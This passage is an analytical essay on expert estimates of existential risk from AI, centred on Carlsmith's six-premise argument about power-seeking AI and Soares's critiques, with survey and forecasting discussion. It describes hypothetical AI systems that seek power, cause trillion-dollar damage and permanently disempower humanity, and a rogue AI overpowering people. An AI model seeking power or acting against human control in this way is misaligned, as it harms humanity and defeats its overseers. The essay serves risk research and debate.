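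Combining the two rows into one overall figure requires the probability of rapid progress. The panelists instead predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match, and their estimate was 23%. An expert could give that estimate and still be nearly certain that most of the panel would not choose the rapid scenario. The institute's report first seemed to present the 23% as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected it after a critic pointed out the difference in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

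Results also depend on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organizers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the 5% question, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection, but also to the changed wording and AI progress since 2023.

Researchers also differ in what they have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about the core ideas of AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes one camp that sees AI as a controllable tool and gives low estimates, and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent and gives high ones. The surveys can't show whether reading more about AI safety would make the first camp worry more,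 because people who already worry are more likely to read about it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith tried to show how he reached his probability estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He split the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. Soares later gave his own quick estimates for the same premises.

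| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Share of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People can affordably build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 85% | 10% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% | 9% |
| A version that would not seek power is much harder to build than one that would but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 95% | 15% |
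| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% | 33% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 2% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **69%** | |

Soares's result is about 13 times Carlsmith's. The last column shows each premise's share of that gap. Because each result is the product of the premises' probabilities, the share is calculated with logarithms, as ln(*s*/*c*) divided by ln(69/5.1), where *s* is Soares's figure for that premise and *c* is Carlsmith's.

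Carlsmith asked readers not to put much weight on his overall estimate. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, it ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Small changes to the premises' probabilities can change the result substantially. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five and treating the last premise as certain would raise the estimate from 5% to about 13%.

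### Whether the structure decides the answer

*Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares, 2021) argues that estimating the risk by multiplying the probabilities of several steps makes it look too small. People who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme probabilities, so they give each step something near 50%. At 50% each, six steps multiply to 1.6% and three to 12.5%, whatever the subject. Soares called this the "multi-stage fallacy".

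If Carlsmith's answer were low because his argument had many steps, a shorter argument should give a higher answer. But his three-premise version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, also came to about 5%. Soares got 77% from the three-step version and 69% from the six-step one, so the longer argument lowered his answer somewhat. Neither comparison is a reliable test, because each man already knew roughly what he believed, and Carlsmith had deliberately kept his versions consistent. Researchers would learn more by giving each version to a different group of people.

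Soares also objected that the estimate depends on which outcome is broken into conditions. Carlsmith listed what has to happen for a catastrophe, so doubt about any premise lowers the estimated risk. Soares offered a list that has the opposite effect, because it covers what humanity needs to survive to 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that approaches alignment competently. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions, humanity's chance of survival is only 22.5%.

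Carlsmith's premises are together enough for a catastrophe, but one could also happen in other ways, so the product of his probabilities is a minimum for the chance of catastrophe. The product of Soares's probabilities is a maximum for the chance of survival, but only if humanity needs all three of his conditions. Carlsmith replied that it might not. For example, people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. If humanity survived whenever all three conditions held and 40% of the time when at least one failed, its overall chance of survival would be about 54%, not 22.5%.

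In his 2022 essay, Soares listed about fifteen things that have to go right. They include researchers foreseeing every lethal problem in time, companies telling real alignment solutions from fake ones, and governments not getting in the way. He conceded that these are correlated, because a civilization competent enough to do one is more likely to do the rest.

That concession has a large effect on the estimate. Suppose there is a 20% chance that humanity is competent. If it is, each of fifteen conditions has a 98% chance of being met; if it isn't, each has a 70% chance. The chance of meeting all fifteen is then about 15%. Multiplying the average chance for each condition, 75.6%, as if the conditions were independent would give 1.5%. Soares's pessimism therefore depends much more on his low opinion of human competence than on the length of his list. His main evidence for that opinion was the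 American response to COVID-19.

A commenter called titotal pointed out that the list omits the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. This is close to Carlsmith's fifth premise, on which he and Soares disagree most. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that human intelligence is easy to surpass, and gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, which took about 72 hours of playing against itself to surpass what people had learned about Go in 2,500 years. He accepted that this does not prove the same for science that needs physical data, and an AI trying to overpower people would probably need such data.

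Carlsmith's question also covers only the period up to 2070. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland argued that asking how people might avoid a catastrophe leads to lower risk estimates than asking how they might reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The second question is closer to what "winning" means on the game board, since a world that avoids catastrophe until 2070 by luck counts as a success only on the first.

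### Difficulty, time or political will

The gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates gives some idea of what separates an optimist from a pessimist. The premise about alignment difficulty accounts for 31% of the gap. The fourth and fifth premises account for almost half, and they depend on how people respond to early disasters and how quickly AI becomes able to overpower humans. Timelines account for only 10%, but this figure understates how much time matters, because in 2021 both men thought such AI would probably exist by 2070. Soares said he would give much better odds if AGI came after that.

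They argued most concretely about the response to disasters. Soares pointed out that the pandemic had cost about $10 trillion and predicted that governments still would not ban gain-of-function research. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling, but noted how strongly countries had reacted to the far smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He thought an AI that killed 50 million people before being stopped would lead to research bans and intense international coordination. Soares agreed that it might, but expected an AI capable of that much harm to be capable of killing everyone. The Hugging Face attack hasn't settled this, because it produced no halt but also did far less than a trillion dollars of damage.

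Other people's estimates depend on different factors. Greenblatt's figure rises more than tenfold as political will disappears. Dalrymple's estimate fell sharply because he came to think alignment was easier. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026) describes him as having come down to 5% while believing that global coordination on safe AI is no longer plausible, so better politics can't explain the drop. Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, sees at least a 25% chance of extinction on the current course. He argues that if people solve alignment without taking it far more seriously, they will have been lucky.

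This suggests that optimists and pessimists disagree mainly about how difficult alignment is, while political will can change one person's estimate a great deal. But the evidence is thin. One reader of Soares's comments thought the main dispute was whether AI learns the goals its developers intend, while another thought global coordination mattered much more. Researchers could test this by asking many people to estimate the probability of each combination of difficulty, time and political will, and the risk under each.

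### What a subjective number is good for

Christiano warned that his estimate is not based on a quantitative model or on how often similar events have happened in the past. Whether someone says 10%, 50% or 90%, the number is that person's opinion.

Forecasters normally earn trust when events happen about as often as they predicted. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a thousand days, it should rain on about a hundred of them. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to check them. Survival provides some evidence, but mostly against very high estimates. If the risk of extinction over the next ten years is 10%, survival is nine times as likely as it would be at 90%, but only 1.2 times as likely as it would be at 25%.

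People can check forecasts about smaller events. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, a rough test of political will. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but the suspension didn't count because the company had already released them. A good record on such questions would be a reason to listen to a forecaster, though it might not carry over to predicting a takeover.

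For some decisions, the exact probability hardly matters. Transformer reports that Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, said companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to reduce the risk to levels people accept from nuclear reactors. By that standard, a 5% risk is as unacceptable as a 50% risk. The difference matters much more to someone deciding whether to protest or resign, because the right choice can reverse as the danger rises.

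A high estimate also doesn't show that the position is unwinnable. Greenblatt could give a 75% risk for a world with almost no political will and still think that determined governments could bring it down to 7%. The two conditional estimates are more useful than their average for judging the game board, because they show how much political will could change the risk.
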